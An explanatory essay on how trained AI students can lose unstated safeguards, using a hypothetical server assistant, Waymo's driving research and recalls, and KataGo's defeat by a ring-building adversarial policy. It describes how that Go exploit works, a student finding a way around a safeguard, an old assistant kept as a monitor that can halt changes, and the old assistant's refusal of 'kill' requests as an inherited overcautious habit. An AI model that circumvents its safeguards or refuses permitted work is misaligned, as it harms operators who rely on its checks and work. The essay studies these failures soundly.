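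A written policy makes it easy to keep some of the server assistant's stated habits and drop others. The engineer writes "take a snapshot before every database change" and leaves out the editing routine and the ban on "kill". For the unexplained stops, the best available rule may be "stop and ask if the log looks unusual". This tells the student to stop but leaves it to decide what is unusual, which the old assistant couldn't explain. Interviews can fill in some of the detail, but the surgeons' accounts stayed incomplete even after prompting. A written reason can also be wrong, like the cassava cook's belief that the final wait is for flavour. A student that reasons from it may find a clever way around the safeguard.

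### What would happen to the four habits?

For the server assistant, the methods would probably have these effects:

| Method | Snapshots | Slow editing | Refusing "kill" | Stopping at odd logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak KL penalty | Lost | Dropped | Dropped | Lost |
| Strong KL penalty | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept where the teacher nearly always stops |
| Weak KL penalty, with a charge for skipping snapshots | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Lost |
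| Correction by an instructed copy of the student | Kept if the instruction mentions them | Dropped | Depends on the instruction | Kept where the copy recognises the danger |
| Written policy | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Kept where the student recognises an odd log |

The strong KL penalty best preserves the unexplained stops, but it also preserves the habits that make the old assistant slow. The engineer could avoid this by applying a strong penalty only to the choice between stopping and carrying on, and a weak one to everything else. The reference for that choice would have to be the old assistant itself, since an imitation might not detect the signs the old assistant responds to. "Kill" requests would need an exemption, or the student would inherit the old assistant's refusals of them.

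The engineer could also keep the old assistant running as a check on the student. The student would do the work, and the old assistant would read each log and could halt a change. This takes extra computation and leaves the old assistant's blind spots in place, but the student would no longer have to retain the stops through its training.

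## What happened where machines overtook their human teachers?

Most of the evidence for these training methods comes from short experiments, but driving and the board game Go offer longer records. In both, machines now do better on average than most people, yet they fail in some situations that people handle easily. Most of these failures can be explained at least as well without assuming that the machines lost something their human teachers knew.

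### Learning to drive from recordings and rewards

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained simulated cars on recordings of more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Most of them worked at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The recordings contain plenty of ordinary driving and very few near-crashes, so a car that only imitates has little to go on when a crash is close. To fill that gap, they combined imitation with reinforcement learning:

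$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log \pi(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

The first term is the reward $R$ that the car earns in simulation, with later rewards counting slightly less ($\gamma = 0.92$). The second term increases with the probability that the car gives to the action $a$ that the human driver took in a recorded situation $s$. Like a KL penalty, it keeps the car's behavior close to the human driver's, but only in situations like those in the recordings $\mathcal{D}$; in other situations, the reward determines what the car learns to do.

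The reward is very simple. If $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle and $e$ is the distance to the edge of the road (negative while the car is on the road), then

$$R = \min(d - 1,\; 0) \;+\; \mathrm{clip}(-1 - e,\; -2,\; 0)$$

where the clip keeps the second part between −2 and 0. The car loses reward when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge, and otherwise earns zero. A car parked in the middle of an empty street would get a perfect score. Making progress, keeping to a lane and obeying traffic lights all have to come from imitation.

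A separate model picked out the recordings most likely to lead to a collision or near-miss. The table shows how often each kind of car, trained on the hardest tenth of the recordings, hit something or left the road during a ten-second test.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
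| Imitation practised in a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenarios, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Over all scenarios, it had no advantage over that method and covered less ground. The gain therefore came where the recordings were least useful for training. But when Lu and colleagues trained on only the hardest 1% of scenarios, the failure rate on those scenarios rose to 7.7% for pure copying and 3.6% for the combined method.

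They also sorted a small sample of failures by type. The counts add up to 40 for each method, so they show the mix of failures but not how often each type occurred.

| Type of failure | Imitation in a simulator | Imitation and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped something in passing | 16 | 8 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Left the road | 8 | 2 |
| Ran a red light and crashed | 2 | 1 |
| Entered the wrong lane or merged badly, and crashed | 0 | 7 |
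| Drove differently from the recording and got hit | 6 | 15 |

Scraping and leaving the road, the two failures that the reward penalises most directly, made up a much smaller share after the reward was added, but crashes from bad lane changes rose from zero to seven. The reward doesn't cover lanes, so the car could learn about them only from the recordings, and the new incentive seems to have weakened what it learned. If both methods were equally prone to these crashes, a 7-to-0 split would occur only about 1% of the time. The sample is small, but this is the closest thing in either field to a student losing an unstated safeguard while improving on average.

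The last row is partly an artefact of the simulation, because the other cars replay their recorded paths and can't brake. It may also reflect a real danger, since drivers rely on the car in front to behave as they expect.

### How safe are the cars now?

The 2022 experiments compared training methods with one another, so they don't show a car overtaking human drivers. The evidence for that comes from the road. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

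| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

That comes to 841 fewer injury crashes and 55 fewer serious ones than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

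The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. It counted only crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* puts the rate at 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06.

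The figures for individual cities are less consistent. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the IIHS found reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Both figures could be right, because the size of the gain depends on which crashes are counted, and the two analyses count different ones.

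Both analyses support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it is a lower standard than a careful driver. Waymo would like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's cars also haven't driven enough miles to support conclusions about deaths alone, and the comparison covers only surface streets because the cars have driven too little on freeways.

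### Closed lanes and a police roadblock

The best-known failures of 2026 happened on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes six occasions in April when its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, or both.

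Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter describes both incidents in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

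California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*), the department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. It noted that this had happened again after the corrections made in response to the May incidents. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and, according to Potter, called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also stopped driverless freeway rides in every other market.

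On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, explains that one was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites the recall notice for at least eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins also reports that three cars entered a closed lane a few days after a 6 November software update meant to reduce the problem. The DMV dates its three-car incident to 5 November, so either there were two such incidents or one of the dates is wrong.

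### A safeguard that an update disabled

An earlier recall is more informative because Waymo identified exactly what went wrong. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but set off again while the bus was still letting children on or off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two features that had worked together until then, one that made the car wait for the bus and one that made it move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the car predicted other road users' actions. With the new predictions, the car sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus it was waiting for, and drove on to get out of its way. Police issued 12 citations, but no collisions occurred. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected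 vehicles in November.

The rule about school buses was still in place, but it had worked only because the old predictions didn't indicate that the waiting car was in the way, and apparently nobody knew the rule depended on this. The server assistant's student could lose its snapshots in the same way. Suppose it has one rule to take snapshots and another to avoid delaying urgent work. If a better scheduler classifies more jobs as urgent, the student may begin to cancel snapshots, even though the engineer never changed the snapshot rule.

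Several of the other recalls also concern stops that the car didn't complete or maintain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a flooded lane on a fast road and slowed down without stopping. Detection can't have been the whole problem, since the cars did slow down for the water. A car that sets off too early while police are giving hand signals has a similar fault.

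### The ring in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its *liberties*, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone and learned entirely by self-play. DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero had won 100 games to 0 against the version that played Lee. KataGo, a powerful open-source program, also learned by self-play.

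Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to find weaknesses in KataGo. The opponent learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, and then to gradually surround the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late, and loses a huge number of stones at once. This strategy won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

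Looking further ahead didn't help KataGo much, as the attack could still beat it when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result by training new attackers:

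| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after training on more attacks | 65,536 | 56% |

The attacker and the amount of search both differ between the two rows, so the fall from 65% to 56% isn't a reliable measure of progress. Both rates are well below 97%, which suggests that the extra training made the attack harder. But KataGo had mostly learned to deal with the rings it had seen. The new attackers built larger rings or put different shapes inside them, and according to the paper, a person can easily handle all these variations.

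### Did the machines lose something their teachers knew?

KataGo had no human teacher, so it can't have lost a human skill in training. It practised against copies of itself, which probably seldom built and attacked large rings, so it got almost no feedback on whether a ring was safe.

Starting from human games might not have prevented this. AlphaGo started from them and still lost its fourth game to Lee after he played a move it had given a very low probability. That was a different weakness, however, and outsiders couldn't try the ring strategy on AlphaGo because DeepMind never released it. Human games may also contain very few large rings. People cope with a ring because they can count its liberties, which works for a group of any shape, but a record of moves doesn't show this counting. A fair test would train two programs, one starting from human games and one from nothing, give both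 the same amount of self-play, and then train a new attacker against each.

KataGo's design could also be at fault. It uses a convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points on the board. One conjecture is that, when stones form a ring, the information travels around it and the network counts the same liberties more than once. The 2024 paper tested a vision transformer, a kind of network that can compare distant points directly. A newly trained attacker beat that too, so the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation.

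The driving failures are harder to classify, because the recall reports describe what the software did without saying how Waymo trained it.

| Failure | Did the system, or an earlier version, get it right? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bad lane changes in simulation | Yes, when trained only by imitation | The reward weakened an imitated habit |
| Setting off beside a school bus | Yes, before the August 2025 release | An update upset the balance between two rules |
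| Entering closed freeway lanes | Unclear | Poor recognition, wrong priorities or both |
| Trying to pass the patrol cars | Unclear | An unfamiliar situation |
| Losing a ring in Go | No | The program never learned it |

Only the top two rows are clear cases of loss, and neither involves knowledge that people can't put into words. Any driver can explain what lanes are for, and the school bus rule is a law. In the simulation, the knowledge was unstated only in that nobody had put it into the reward.

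The closed lanes more plausibly involve tacit knowledge. Drivers know that cones mean "keep out", but they also recognise a closure when the cones are widely spaced, knocked over or half hidden by a truck. And they know, without having ranked the two dangers, that they shouldn't swerve into a lane full of workers to avoid debris. Waymo's two suggested causes correspond to these two skills, but to show that the cars had lost them, Waymo would need an earlier version of the software, or one trained only on human driving, that stayed out of the same closures.

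The patrol cars are a broken-leg cue, rare enough that the software may never have had a useful example. Most human drivers have seldom seen police hold back a whole freeway either, but they stay behind because they understand why a police car is weaving across the lanes. A student could copy millions of miles of ordinary driving without gaining that understanding.

Unfamiliar inputs probably contribute to most of these failures, but if they were the whole explanation, more examples should solve the problem. In both fields, more examples helped less than the developers hoped. KataGo lost to new rings after training on old ones, and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again four months after an update meant to keep them out. An engineer who repairs a student with examples of a failure should therefore test it on new variations of that failure, not just the original cases.

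### Weighing the average against the exceptions

On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars have avoided hundreds of injuries, which far outweighs the harm from their unusual failures. The construction-zone incidents of April and May and the one on Route 101 involved no injuries, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

That clean record offers limited reassurance because it covers only 16 entries into construction zones. Even if each entry had a 17% chance of injuring someone, all 16 would pass without injury about 5% of the time. This calculation treats the entries as independent, although seven happened on one day. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate a rate per mile for these incidents and compare it with human drivers' rate, because the company hasn't published enough about its freeway driving.

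A weakness is also worse when many machines share it than when one person has it. Every car running the same software may misread a row of cones that a single human driver would misread. The ring strategy hardly affects KataGo's overall win rate at Go while few opponents know it, but once someone publishes it, any opponent can use it.

California's DMV could respond to the occasional failures of Waymo's cars without disregarding their good average record. It closed freeways to the cars but let them keep driving on surface streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest and where they provide more than half a million rides a week. The restriction makes some journeys longer and more expensive. To get it lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, which its low overall crash rate doesn't establish.
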